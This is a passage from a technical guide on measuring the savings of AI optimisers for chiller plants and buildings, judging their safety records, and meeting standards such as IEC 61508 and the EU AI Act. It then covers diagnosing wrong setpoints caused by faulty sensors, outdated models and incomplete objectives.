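Weather is the most familiar source of error when comparing controllers over different periods. Suppose a plant uses 300 kW in cool hours and 500 kW in hot ones, and a new optimiser saves 10 kW in both. The old controller ran through the summer, when 70% of the hours were hot, and averaged 440 kW. The optimiser ran through the autumn, when 30% were hot, and averaged 350 kW. Comparing the two averages gives a saving of 20%, but comparing hours with similar weather gives 3% for cool hours and 2% for hot ones. Changes in load cause the same error, because an office that empties in August will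 make whichever controller is running that month look more efficient.

Zhan and colleagues' highest figure, 21%, needs some caution for this reason. It comes from comparing 24 hours in November, when the software controlled every unit, with seven and a half hours in May under the ordinary controllers. Weather affects a server room much less than an office, and a before-and-after test in November also showed a clear fall. Still, the 14–18% from three days in the same week of May is the safer range to quote.

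Which equipment a measurement covers matters as much as the dates. In one server room, the power used by the cooling units fell from 24.5 to 19.9 kW, a saving of 19% but only 4.6 kW in a room where the servers drew about 550 kW. The software had slowed the fans and opened the water valves a little further, which shifts some of the work to chillers and pumps outside the measurement. Zhan and colleagues checked for this and found that the pump speed and water temperature stayed steady, but they did not include the chillers' electricity in the saving. BCOOLER's figures cover the chiller plant, so they would not include any extra power used by fans elsewhere in the building if warmer water made them work harder. Owners pay for the whole site's electricity, so they should check the site meter as well.

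A controller can also save energy by providing less heating or cooling. Mulayim and colleagues found that the house averaged 19.9 °C under the ordinary settings, 19.1 °C under model predictive control (MPC) and 18.3 °C under reinforcement learning. When they compared days by the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, to remove the effect of keeping the house cooler, the savings fell from 18.1% to 11.3% for MPC and from 20.9% to 8.0% for reinforcement learning, which means that more than half of the reinforcement learning saving had come from leaving the occupants colder.

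The baseline may have changed too. Engineers tuned the conventional rules while preparing the buildings for BCOOLER's trials. Luo and colleagues conclude that the software would probably save more at an average plant, which seems right. But suppose tuning cuts a plant's average power draw from 400 to 380 kW, and an optimiser then cuts it by another 9%, to about 346 kW. A vendor who measures from 400 kW can advertise a 13.5% saving, although more than a third of it came from tuning, which the owner could have done without AI.

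Carry-over between controllers is easier to miss. If one controller lets a building warm up in the evening, the next has to use energy to remove that heat. In the two models of the Indiana house, warming it by 1 °C takes 4.8 and 6.5 kWh of heat, so a controller that ends its day a degree too cold leaves that much heating to the next one. BCOOLER's team excluded the first two hours after every handover. Two hours is plenty for a water loop to settle but may be too short for the concrete in a large building. The owner can check for carry-over by comparing the two halves of each day. A smaller saving in the second half suggests that some of the saving came from the day before.

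The way savings are averaged can also mislead. Suppose an optimiser saves 15% during the half of the year when a plant uses 200 kW and 4% during the hotter half, when it uses 500 kW. The time-weighted average saving is 9.5%, but electricity use falls by only 7.1% because the plant uses most of its electricity in the hotter half. An optimiser that does best at low load, as BCOOLER did, will look better when savings are weighted by time than by energy.

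Google's figure of a 40% reduction in cooling energy is the best known in the field and one of the hardest to check. Other researchers have criticised it for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

An owner can avoid most of these problems with a simple trial. The owner divides the calendar into pairs of days and tosses a coin to decide which controller runs first in each pair. They keep the same software version throughout, record comfort and every crossed limit along with energy use, and choose the calculation method before looking at any results. A trial in spring and another in the hottest month will reveal more than one long trial in mild weather.

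### What a clean record can prove

BCOOLER ran each plant for about 45 days, and Luo and colleagues describe no serious harm during the trials. That sounds reassuring until someone works out how much risk it leaves open. If a serious event had a probability *p* on any one day, independently of the other days, the chance of getting through *n* days without one would be

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

After 45 days without a serious event, the 95% upper confidence limit on *p*, the daily probability of one, is 6.4%. At that value, a clean record of 45 days has a 5% chance. The common shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of days, gives 6.7%, or about 24 serious events a year. Nobody believes the true rate was close to that, but this belief rests on engineering knowledge of chiller plants, and the 45 days add little evidence for it.

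The table applies the shortcut to other records and takes each as free of serious events.

| Record | Highest rate it allows | In events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days, one BCOOLER site | 6.7% a day | 24 |
| 2,000 hours, the server rooms | 3.6% a day | 13 |
| Four years, the ENEOS column | 0.2% a day | 0.75 |
| Thirty years | 0.03% a day | 0.1 |

So four years of routine operation without a serious event can't rule out an average of one every 16 months. The owner of the reactor in the earlier example wanted no more than one hazardous event in 1,000 years, and showing that would take a clean record of 3,000 years.

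These figures are too favourable because they assume that days are independent. If an event could happen only in hot weather, and 10 of the 45 days were hot, the record is consistent with a rate as high as 26% on each hot day. If the cause is a thermometer that drifts out of calibration every few years, the drift may not occur at all in 45 days. The count of days also restarts from zero with each new version of the software.

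Serious harm is rare, so evidence about it has to come from lesser events that happen more often and are easier to count, such as water half a degree over its limit, a rejected command, or a chiller stopped by its own cut-out. If the water crossed 46 °F on 12 of the days the optimiser ran and on 4 of the days the conventional rules ran, the owner has useful evidence about the risk long before anyone is harmed.

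The protection needs its own tests. By the same shortcut, a device must work on 300 demands in a row to show that it fails on no more than 1 in 100. One plant will never see that many real demands, but a manufacturer with thousands of identical devices can have the data, and regular tests on site show whether the installed device still works. Layer of protection analysis can then combine the device's failure rate with the demand rate to estimate how often an event occurs that is too rare for any trial to measure directly.

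The remaining tests come from the hazard review's list of unsafe commands. For each command, engineers can force the optimiser to send it in a simulator, under the worst conditions the plant is likely to meet, and check whether something independent of the optimiser stops the harm in time. They learn more from one failure in these tests than from a month of trouble-free operation in mild weather.

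Records from many sites can also help. If a vendor has run 100 similar plants for a year without a serious event, that record is still consistent with a rate of up to 3 events per 100 plant-years. The buyer should ask whether all the plants ran the same version, how many had a summer like the buyer's, and whether the vendor counts plants where operators switched the optimiser off in the second month.

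## Meeting safety standards and the law

Before an optimiser controls anything, someone has to approve it. That may be a plant manager, a safety engineer, an insurer or, for some products, an outside assessor. The approver should ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does the optimiser perform a safety function?
2. Can it defeat a safety function that something else performs?
3. Which legal duties already apply to the plant?
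4. Who answers for a change to the model?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the optimiser itself has to meet functional-safety standards. This is so hard for learned software that the owner should usually redesign the installation instead. The second question matters even if the optimiser only saves energy.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

A safety function detects a dangerous condition and brings the equipment to a safe state, for example by closing a reactor's steam valve within two seconds if the pressure passes 12 bar. IEC 61508 requires designers to specify each safety function this precisely, decide how reliable it has to be, and show that the finished system achieves that reliability.

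IEC 61508 covers two kinds of failure. Hardware wears out more or less at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate. A design mistake, such as a wrong number in a program, causes the same failure whenever the same conditions occur, and no test of the hardware will reveal it. The standard is meant to prevent such mistakes by controlling how people work. Engineers write down each requirement, trace it to a part of the design and to a test, have independent people assess the result, and analyse the effects of every later change.

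IEC 61511 applies these principles to process plants. Ordinary control doesn't need a safety integrity level as long as the owner claims only the small risk reduction described earlier. An optimiser belongs in this category, so its errors count as extra demands on the trips, which can stay conventional.

Learned components are poorly suited to the requirements for safety functions. A reviewer can read the line of code that closes a valve at 12 bar, but can't identify the part of a neural network that keeps water below 45.5 °F. Testing can't make up for this, because there are too many possible inputs. BCOOLER's networks took in 50 measurements, and testing every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take about 36 years at a million tests a second. Retraining also replaces the network that the assessor examined, and BCOOLER's networks were retrained every day.

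### The new documents on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, covers three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design safety functions. An optimiser with independent trips falls under the second use. TR 5469 describes risk factors, methods and processes for each use, but it is a technical report and sets no requirements. It therefore can't support a vendor's claim that an optimiser is "certified to TR 5469".

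A technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered its first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. The second part gives guidance. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, it covers the same three uses of AI, with specific material on machine learning and general advice on how security threats can affect safety. The third part contains worked examples, and ISO/IEC listed it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

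For now, an approver can use TR 5469 as a checklist and apply IEC 61508 or IEC 61511 to the protection around the optimiser. Anyone citing TS 22440 in a contract should first check the status of each part.

### When the EU AI Act treats an optimiser as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. An optimiser can be high-risk if it is a safety component in a regulated product or in the running of critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act includes such infrastructure because failures in it may endanger lives on a large scale (Recital 55).

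The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

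Arguing that an optimiser only saves energy is therefore not a complete defence. The definition mentions property, but the exception for optimisers whose failure is dangerous mentions only health and safety, so it is unclear how a court would treat an optimiser that could at worst let ice wreck a chiller.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though its purpose is efficiency. Software that adjusts heating schedules to a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of failure is discomfort or a higher bill. The guidelines count drift, late outputs and wrong outputs as malfunctions, as well as crashes, but the danger must be more than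 theoretical.

The European Commission published the draft in May, so it quotes the definition from before the July amendment. That definition already included the test of what happens on failure, so the combustion example should still apply. The Commission also notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

For regulated products, a further condition is that the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Selling the optimiser separately does not avoid this, because the draft guidelines apply equally to add-ons, software updates and remote services. The July regulation moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The maker of a large compressor with a built-in AI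 safety component will therefore have most of its duties under the Machinery Regulation. Pressure equipment and gas appliances stay under the AI Act itself.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety component in machinery, through the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
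| System already in use before its date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

### An energy optimiser for an office

Suppose an optimiser sets the chilled-water temperature, supply-air temperature and fan speeds in an office block. The vendor sells it to cut electricity bills, so it has no safety function.

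An optimiser might defeat a safety function. In some buildings the ventilation fans also extract smoke during a fire, and an optimiser that slows a fan to save power must lose control of it as soon as the fire panel takes over. An engineer can test this by starting the fire mode while the optimiser is commanding a low fan speed.

The owner's existing duties on fire safety, fresh air, legionella and the inspection of refrigeration equipment still apply. The AI Act adds little to these because an office's own cooling plant is not a public supply of heating or electricity. The closest product in the guidelines is a smart thermostat, which the Commission does not consider a safety component if its failure causes only discomfort and higher bills.

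If a clinic moves into the ground floor, a cooling failure could make patients ill. The optimiser might then meet the definition of a safety component, but it would be high-risk in law only if it belonged to a product that needs third-party assessment. An optimiser can therefore be dangerous without being legally high-risk, so the approver can't substitute the legal category for the hazard review.

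### An optimiser that sets pressure in a water network

A water company might use an optimiser to set the pressure at its pumps and valves, lowering it at night to reduce leakage. If the pressure falls too far, upper floors and fire hydrants can run dry, and dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through the leaks. A main can burst if the pressure rises too high or changes too suddenly.

The vendor's brochure is the first document to check, because the Commission takes a system's intended purpose from its sales material as well as its instructions and technical documents. A product sold to save energy and water has no safety function, but a promise to prevent burst mains could give it one, because preventing bursts protects property.

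The critical-infrastructure route also requires a government to have designated the network's operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines. The same optimiser at an undesignated company falls outside this route, although a pressure failure would harm its customers in the same way. An operator doesn't have to tell vendors that it is a critical entity, but it can demand compliance with the high-risk rules in its purchasing documents.

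Whether the optimiser counts as a safety component is harder to settle. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines require a component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and exclude systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help site, pull in both directions:

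| Example | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a water-monitoring system | High-risk | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Software that adjusts traffic lights | High-risk | It directly affects road safety |
| Traffic-flow analysis | Not high-risk | It does not itself change the traffic controls |
| Electricity-grid optimisation by forecasting demand | Not high-risk | Other systems handle the core safety functions |

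The water optimiser has the same purpose as the grid forecaster, but it acts directly on the network, like the traffic-light software. The July amendment strengthens the case for calling it high-risk, because an optimiser can fall back within the definition if its failure would be dangerous, and a regulation takes precedence over draft guidance. Lawyers could still argue about how that exception fits with the guidelines' narrower test for infrastructure.

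A designated company should plan for high-risk status under the AI Act if the effects of a wrong setpoint could reach its customers. It has a much better case against that status if separate devices, with their own gauges, keep the pressure within safe limits whatever setpoint the optimiser sends. The company would need these devices for safety even without the Act. If they hold the pressure between 1.5 and 6 bar, and the company has shown that every part of the network is safe across that range, the worst the optimiser could do is waste water and energy.

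A company could avoid the new duties by installing the optimiser before December 2027, but the exemption would end if the design changed significantly after that date. Few owners will want to go without major updates for the life of a water network.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

Outside Europe, and for European plants that are not high-risk, the most relevant official advice is the voluntary joint guidance from CISA, Australia's cyber-security centre and seven partner agencies. The agencies wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure, but it also covers building management systems, so office owners can use it too.

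The agencies urge caution with AI that acts directly on control and advise owners to limit such control where no person is in the loop. Applied strictly, that advice would count against BCOOLER's closed-loop operation. An owner could reasonably answer that a narrow band, a tested acceptance check and approval of unusual changes achieve the same aim better than a person clicking "accept" 288 times a day.

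CISA also wants owners to set thresholds, such as for performance or safety, at which the plant returns to a system without AI. A safety threshold can be a measured limit, such as the earlier rule of 46 °F for ten minutes. A performance threshold can use the model's prediction errors. In the earlier safety margin example, 99% of predictions fifteen minutes ahead were within 1.0 °F, so about three of the day's 288 predictions should miss by more than that. An owner might hand control back after 15 such misses in a day. Misses tend to cluster on hot afternoons, so the owner should first try the threshold on the records from shadow mode.

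The guidance is bluntest about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can produce plausible but false information. A language model could still propose chilled-water temperatures within a band that other software enforces, but the guidance rules out letting it choose the band or decide whether a doubtful sensor is safe to ignore or whether an operator may bypass a trip.

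The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards are of limited help because they mostly suit office-type computing. They also say that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

### Which changes need fresh approval

An approval covers a particular optimiser on a particular plant, and both will change. Process plants already handle such changes through a procedure called management of change. In the United States, the rules on highly hazardous chemicals require a written procedure for any change to a covered process except a "replacement in kind", one that meets the original design specification. A new pump of the same model qualifies, but a retrained network has no design drawing to check it against, so the owner has to write the specification, mainly as a set of tests that every new model must pass.

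The owner can then approve the retraining procedure once instead of approving 365 models a year. The approval should fix the inputs, setpoints, limits, objective, network structure, pass marks and method for restoring the previous model. A person should review any change outside those terms. The table lists suggested ways to handle common changes.

| Change | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining within the approved procedure | None, if the model passes every automatic test |
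| Retraining after new equipment, a moved sensor or a long shutdown | An engineer reviews the tests, then runs the model in shadow mode |
| A narrower limit | An operator may apply it at once, and an engineer reviews it |
| A wider limit or an extra setpoint | Full approval, starting with the hazard review |
| A new objective, such as cost instead of energy | Full approval, because the optimiser will seek different operating points |
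| A vendor update to the code or network structure | Repeat the simulation, fault tests and shadow mode |
| A new use of the building, such as a clinic | Repeat the hazard review, even though the software is the same |
| A change to a trip or its settings | Approval under the functional-safety procedure, outside the optimiser project |

Even a change of objective that looks minor can move a plant into conditions that earlier tests barely covered. For example, if electricity is cheap at night, an optimiser that minimises cost may cool the water far more before dawn than one that minimises energy, and could then spend hours near the freezing limit.

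Even a narrower limit needs a quick check for conflicts with the other limits. The software can run this check when the operator enters the value. If it finds a conflict, it should offer to hand control to the fallback sequence rather than reject the operator's limit.

Small changes from routine retraining can also add up to a large one. Suppose each night's model moves the usual chilled-water setpoint by 0.1 °F in the same direction. A comparison with the previous night's model will never raise an alarm, but after 30 nights the setpoint has moved by 3 °F. The automatic test should compare each new model with the last one that a person approved, using the same recorded situations each time.

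The AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. If the provider describes the planned changes in advance and the original conformity assessment covers them, the changes do not count as a substantial modification and do not need a new assessment. An owner who wants daily retraining should therefore ask the vendor to describe it in the technical documentation from the start.

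### What the log must hold

The log should let an engineer reconstruct any command months later. For each command it needs:

- the time, and the versions of the model, the software and the list of limits;
- the readings used, with their own times;
- the setpoints sent, and the predictions, margins and limits behind them;
- the setpoints that the plant applied, or the reason it rejected them;
- who or what was in control, and any override.

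A separate record should list each change with the name of the person who approved it, the reason for it and the test results. CISA advises giving the AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the optimiser or an operator using the same account entered a setpoint of 46 °F.

Full records of the commands take up too little storage to justify recording less. For a plant like BCOOLER's, each command involves about 124 numbers: 50 measurements, 12 setpoints sent, 12 setpoints applied, and an average and a standard deviation for each of 25 predictions. This adds up to 13 million numbers a year, or about 100 megabytes. The owner also has to keep the old models, because the inputs alone don't explain a setpoint if the network that produced it has been deleted.

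A good test of the log is to pick an old command at random each month and recompute it from the stored model and inputs. If the setpoint differs, something is missing from the log. If the optimiser randomises its experiments, the log also needs the random seed. This test may be impossible with a language model on a vendor's server, since the vendor can change or withdraw the model, and its answers are usually partly random. In that case, the owner should at least keep the exact input and answer.

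The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. That is too short for a cooling plant, where a fault that appears one August may not matter again until the next. Keeping the logs for two years would cover two summers at very little cost.

### Who answers for a change

The owner, who knows the plant, should be responsible for the limits, the protection and the decision to run. The vendor should be responsible for whether the software, which it knows best, meets its specification. A contract can determine who pays after an accident, but it will not usually remove the owner's duty to protect the people in the building.

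This division most often fails when vendors update software remotely. If a vendor updates a hundred sites overnight, each owner has software that nobody has tested on their plant. The contract should let the owner delay an update and return to the previous version, and the acceptance check can enforce this by rejecting commands from any version not on the approved list. If a security fix is urgent, the plant can run on its fallback sequence until the tests are complete.

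CISA recommends that contracts state which AI features a product contains and let the operator switch them off. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This should include faults found at other customers' sites. For example, if an optimiser misreads free-cooling mode at one hospital, every other owner of the same software needs to know before their own plant next switches to free cooling.

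Under the AI Act, an owner who puts an ordinary optimiser to a high-risk use can replace the vendor as its legal "provider" and take on the duties of a manufacturer. This could happen, for example, if the owner adapts an office product to control water pressure. Under the July amendments, the original vendor must normally help by supplying technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. It need not provide any of this if it clearly specified that its product must not become a high-risk system. An owner planning such a use should check for this exclusion before buying, because the conformity assessment may be impossible to complete without the vendor's documents.

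## Diagnosing wrong setpoints caused by sensors, models and objectives

When an optimiser sends a harmful setpoint, the log usually shows where the error began. An engineer should first compare the readings behind the command with an independent instrument. If the readings were true, the next step is to compare the prediction with what the plant actually did, which tests the model. If the prediction was also right, the optimiser did what its objective and limits asked for, and one of those is wrong. (Conflicting limits are a different problem, since they usually produce no command at all.)

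Diagnosis starts with the sensors because a false reading can make a sound model look faulty, and retraining the model on those readings would build the sensor's error into it.

### False readings

A chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, so BCOOLER learned to send the chiller a setpoint of 47 °F to bring the main reading up to its 45 °F limit. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but in describing the case they don't mention checking the readings against a third thermometer.

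A gap of 2 °F doesn't show which thermometer is wrong:

| | Chiller's thermometer reads 2 °F high | Main thermometer reads 2 °F low |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | 47 °F | 47 °F |
| Chiller's display | 47 °F | 47 °F |
| Main pipe's display | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| True water temperature | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| Result | Just within the limit | 2 °F over the limit |

The displays are identical in both columns, so any check that relies on them would report full compliance.

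If the main thermometer was the faulty one, a conventional controller with a setpoint of 45 °F would have delivered water at 45 °F, and the fault would have done no harm. The optimiser turned the fault into a violation by using 2 °F that only seemed to be spare. The violation would also look like good performance, because water 2 °F warmer adds 12 kW to the reported saving at the 6 kWh per degree-hour assumed in the earlier penalty example.

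Luo and colleagues compared the two thermometers during hours when only one chiller was running, because the same water then passes both. The two readings should then be equal, apart from a small difference due to the thermometers' positions. This test shows that the thermometers disagree and when they began to. To find out which is wrong, someone has to put a recently calibrated thermometer in the same pipe. Until then, the optimiser should apply the 45 °F limit to the higher of the two readings.

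Adjusting one plant thermometer to match the other can hide an error. If the main thermometer reads 2 °F low and a technician lowers the chiller's reading to match, any alarm on their difference will stop, but the plant will then send out water 2 °F too warm, even under the conventional rules.

Even a correct repair can make the optimiser's model inaccurate. Suppose the chiller's thermometer was the faulty one and a technician recalibrates it. A setpoint of 47 °F now produces water at 47 °F, but the optimiser has learned from months of data that this setpoint produces water at 45 °F. Luo and colleagues' graphs show a large jump of this kind after a recalibration. BCOOLER retrained daily on all the data to date, so after three months, one day of new readings would make up only about 1% of the total. The engineer should switch the optimiser off before the repair, correct or remove the old readings,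 and retrain and test the model before switching it back on.

Two sensors can also mislead an optimiser when neither is faulty. In the Indiana house, the learning controller's model used a thermometer in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. Mulayim and colleagues say this mismatch added noise to the controller's training data, and give it as one reason why some of what the controller learned was implausible.

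Luo and colleagues don't describe the setpoints that resulted from the stuck, missing and wrong-unit readings found at BCOOLER's live sites, so the following examples are inferences from how such an optimiser works.

If the main thermometer sticks at 43 °F, the optimiser calculates a 2 °F margin and raises the setpoint. Because the reading doesn't change, it calculates the same margin each time and keeps raising the setpoint. At half a degree every five minutes, the setpoint can climb from 43 °F to the top of its range, 52 °F, in an hour and a half.

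A gap in the data causes a smaller error if the software fills it with an earlier reading, as BCOOLER did within a set look-back period. In the earlier clinic example, the water warmed by 5.4 °F an hour, so a reading 15 minutes old would be about 1.4 °F too low.

A wrong unit can disable a limit. If an upper limit of 45 is meant in Fahrenheit but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 7 °C passes the test, but so would water at 44 °C (111 °F).

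| Fault | What an operator sees | Test that confirms it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Two nearby thermometers disagree by a growing amount | A reference thermometer in the same pipe | Obey the more cautious reading, then repair and retrain |
| Stuck value | A flat line while the load changes | Lower the setpoint by 1 °F and see whether the reading follows | Hand the setpoints that depend on it to the fallback sequence |
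| Gap | A new command based on an old reading | Compare the time of the reading with the time of the command | Shorten the look-back period for sensors behind a limit |
| Wrong unit | A limit that never restricts the optimiser, even on hot days | Read the gauge on the pipe and convert | Correct the unit and recheck every limit that uses the sensor |

A simulation shows how closely the effects of a failing sensor can resemble a saving. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) modelled a four-zone building in California in August, with a learned controller that set the airflow directly. At every one-minute step, the room thermometers had a fixed chance of reporting a random value between 10 and 40 °C instead of the true temperature.

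| Chance of a false reading | Energy cost | Time outside the comfort band, best and worst zones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 0% and 1.4% |
| 10% | 246 | 1.7% and 9.3% |
| 40% | 221 | 15% and 31% |
| 80% | 188 | 36% and 60% |

The energy cost fell by 27% as the sensors got worse. A lower cooling bill in August suggests that the rooms were mostly too warm. An owner who watched only the energy meter would have mistaken the fault for an improvement.

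The team then added a network that estimated each temperature from earlier data, and another that chose between the estimate and the reading. With 80% false readings, the worst zone was outside its band only 4% of the time, but the cost rose to 321, about a quarter more than with healthy sensors. Longer faults were harder to handle. When each fault lasted five steps and had a 10% chance of starting at any step, the worst zone was outside its band 18% of the time, compared with 43% without the extra networks. A slow drift would probably be harder still, because it also corrupts the earlier data behind the estimate. Drift and constant errors make up more than 25% of faults in the boxes that control the air supply to each zone, according to a figure cited in the paper.

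Some sensor faults do no harm until the season changes. *A Simulation Based Approach to Impact Assessment of Physical Faults*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, modelled errors in the supply-air and outdoor-air thermometers of a large commercial building, and a stuck cooling valve. Each fault's effect depended on the control rules and the season. For example, an outdoor thermometer that reads 3 °C low may matter little in July but could switch a plant to free cooling too early in October. The owner should therefore check the outdoor thermometer before the first cool weeks of autumn.

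### Models that no longer fit the plant

The best-documented model failure on a live process comes from oil refining. *Performance Evaluation of Real Industrial RTO Systems* (2016) examined real-time optimisation (RTO) systems on crude-oil distillation units at two Brazilian refineries. RTO software periodically calculates the most profitable targets and passes them to lower-level controllers. These systems used a conventional engineering model of the process rather than a learned one.

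One system ran 1,000 times in three months. Each run first adjusted a model of about 100,000 equations to fit recent measurements, then used it to calculate new targets. The adjustment step found a solution in only 59.7% of the runs. The crude oil changed about once a week, but the model's estimates of its composition often jumped by as much as 20% between runs about an hour and a half apart. The model treated many other quantities as constant, so errors in the sensors and equations distorted the few values it could adjust.

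The model was also valid only for steady operation. The software tested for steadiness before each run, but users could set the tolerance, and with the settings in use, flows that were still changing sometimes passed the test.

Every successful run predicted a higher profit, though the median gain was only 0.01%. When the next run recalculated the profit, the median result was lower than the previous run had predicted. Both figures come from the model, not the refinery's accounts, so they don't prove that the refinery lost money, but they suggest that many of the new targets were responses to noise.

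Learned models have a similar weakness in unfamiliar conditions. CISA warns that models can become less accurate when new data differ from the training data or when a production process changes, but gives no examples. Suppose a chiller plant's model was trained on loads of up to 800 tons and the building needs 950 on a very hot day. The model may extend the trend from lower loads, but the chillers reach full capacity at 900 tons, and above that load the water starts to warm.

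*A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) deals with this by retraining the controller regularly and keeping its actions close to current ones, which may sacrifice some savings. This limits how far the controller can move the plant from familiar conditions, but the weather can still push the plant outside them.

As a chiller gets dirtier, a model trained on older data overestimates its capacity, so the optimiser may stop a second chiller that the building needs. After cleaning, the model underestimates the capacity, so the optimiser keeps an unnecessary chiller running. Only the first error can overheat the building, but the second may last longer because nobody complains. Luo and colleagues observed the changes in chiller performance in real plants, but the effect on setpoints is an inference.

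Software can also keep controlling a plant or building as it did before a change of operating mode. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) describes a simulated building whose comfort range changed for the summer. The learned controller adapted poorly and usually kept the building below the new minimum temperature, by up to about 2.4 °C.

Finally, a prediction can be accurate but end too soon. BCOOLER predicted energy use only 15 minutes ahead. Letting the 100 cubic metres of water in the clinic example warm by 1 °F avoids about 65 kWh of cooling, or 13 kWh of electricity if the chillers provide 5 kWh of cooling per kWh of electricity. Within the 15 minutes, all of that electricity counts as a saving, although the plant must remove the heat later to return the water to its original temperature.

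BCOOLER used fixed rules for stopping chillers and did not choose the order in which they started. That order could change only every few weeks, and each chiller had to run its share of the time over several weeks, so the software would have had to predict weeks ahead.

| Failure | What an operator sees | Test that confirms it | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting to noise | Targets move while the feed and weather are steady | Repeat the calculation with small random errors added to the readings | Ignore predicted gains smaller than the spread of the results | Live refinery |
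| Unfamiliar conditions | Large prediction errors on the hottest or busiest days | Compare the readings, singly and in pairs, with the range of the training data | Use the fallback sequence outside that range | Argued |
| Dirty or newly cleaned equipment | Errors in predicted power that grow slowly or jump after maintenance | Compare hours with the same load and weather before and after | Retrain mainly on data from after the change | Equipment changes live, wrong setpoints argued |
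| New operating mode | Errors that start when the mode changes | Run recorded readings from that mode through the model | Test and approve each mode separately | Simulation |
| Short horizon | Savings that disappear over a whole day | Compare predicted and metered energy over four hours | Predict further ahead, or use a fixed rule | BCOOLER's horizon live, false saving argued |

If none of these tests explains the error, the engineer should use the sensitivity tests described earlier to check whether the model's predictions respond to changes in the setpoints.

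### Costs missing from the objective

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a learning controller maximises its score exactly as written. The controller incurs no penalty for effects that neither the score nor the constraints cover.

Comfort objectives often omit humidity. Ziadi and colleagues measured comfort by temperature alone because their test system lacked the sensors for anything more, and they describe this kind of penalty as standard in learned building control. In a chiller plant, an optimiser with this penalty could set the chilled water too warm. Moisture in air at 24 °C (75 °F) and 50% humidity starts to condense at about 55 °F. Water at 45 °F cools the coils well below that and dries the air. Water at 52 °F, the highest setpoint BCOOLER could send, is only 3 °F below the condensation point, so the coils remove little moisture. The room can then stay at 24 °C while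 it becomes damp enough for mould to grow.

The objective sometimes omits air quality even when the software controls the ventilation. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), a simulated controller sets the heating and cooling temperatures and the strength of the ventilation, but its objective includes only energy and temperature. On a hot day, fresh air adds to the cooling load, so the least ventilation allowed will tend to score best. Then only the lower limit on ventilation protects the occupants, so the engineer has to set it for a full room.

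A faulty sensor can also remove a penalty from the score. The score in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) counts discomfort only when people are present and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants is above 20%, which saves energy in an empty building. If the occupancy sensor on a real site stuck at zero, the score would count only energy, and the best choice would be to heat or cool as little as possible.

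The Indiana trial is a small real-world example of an incomplete objective. Two of the occupants' three complaints came when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had asked for at that time. The objective used a schedule of preferred temperatures that didn't fully describe their comfort. The controller also adjusted the weights in its objective as it learned, and the weight on the heat pump's energy use fell to zero. Mulayim and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. If a controller can change its own objective, the log should record the weights along with the setpoints.

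A setpoint change can also reduce the energy use on one meter and raise it on another. Suppose a data centre lets warmer air reach its servers and saves 20 kW of cooling, but the fans inside the servers speed up and use 25 kW more. If the objective counts only cooling power, the optimiser reports a saving although the site uses 5 kW more overall. *Employing Federated Learning for Training Autonomous HVAC Systems* (2024) describes a score that adds the power of the computing equipment to that of the cooling, which would reveal the increase.

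BCOOLER benefited from an objective that covered the whole chiller plant, including the cooling towers. It often chose colder condenser water than the conventional rules did. This increased the towers' power use but reduced the plant's total because the chillers worked less. If the objective had counted only the chillers' power, BCOOLER might have run the towers at full capacity.

| Missing cost | Setpoint it encourages | First sign | Test that confirms it |
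|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | Warmer chilled water | Clammy rooms at a normal temperature | Log the humidity for a week under each controller |
| Air quality | The least ventilation allowed | Stuffy rooms when they are full | Measure carbon dioxide at full occupancy |
| Wear | Frequent changes in the number of machines | A rising count of starts | Compare starts per day with the old rules |
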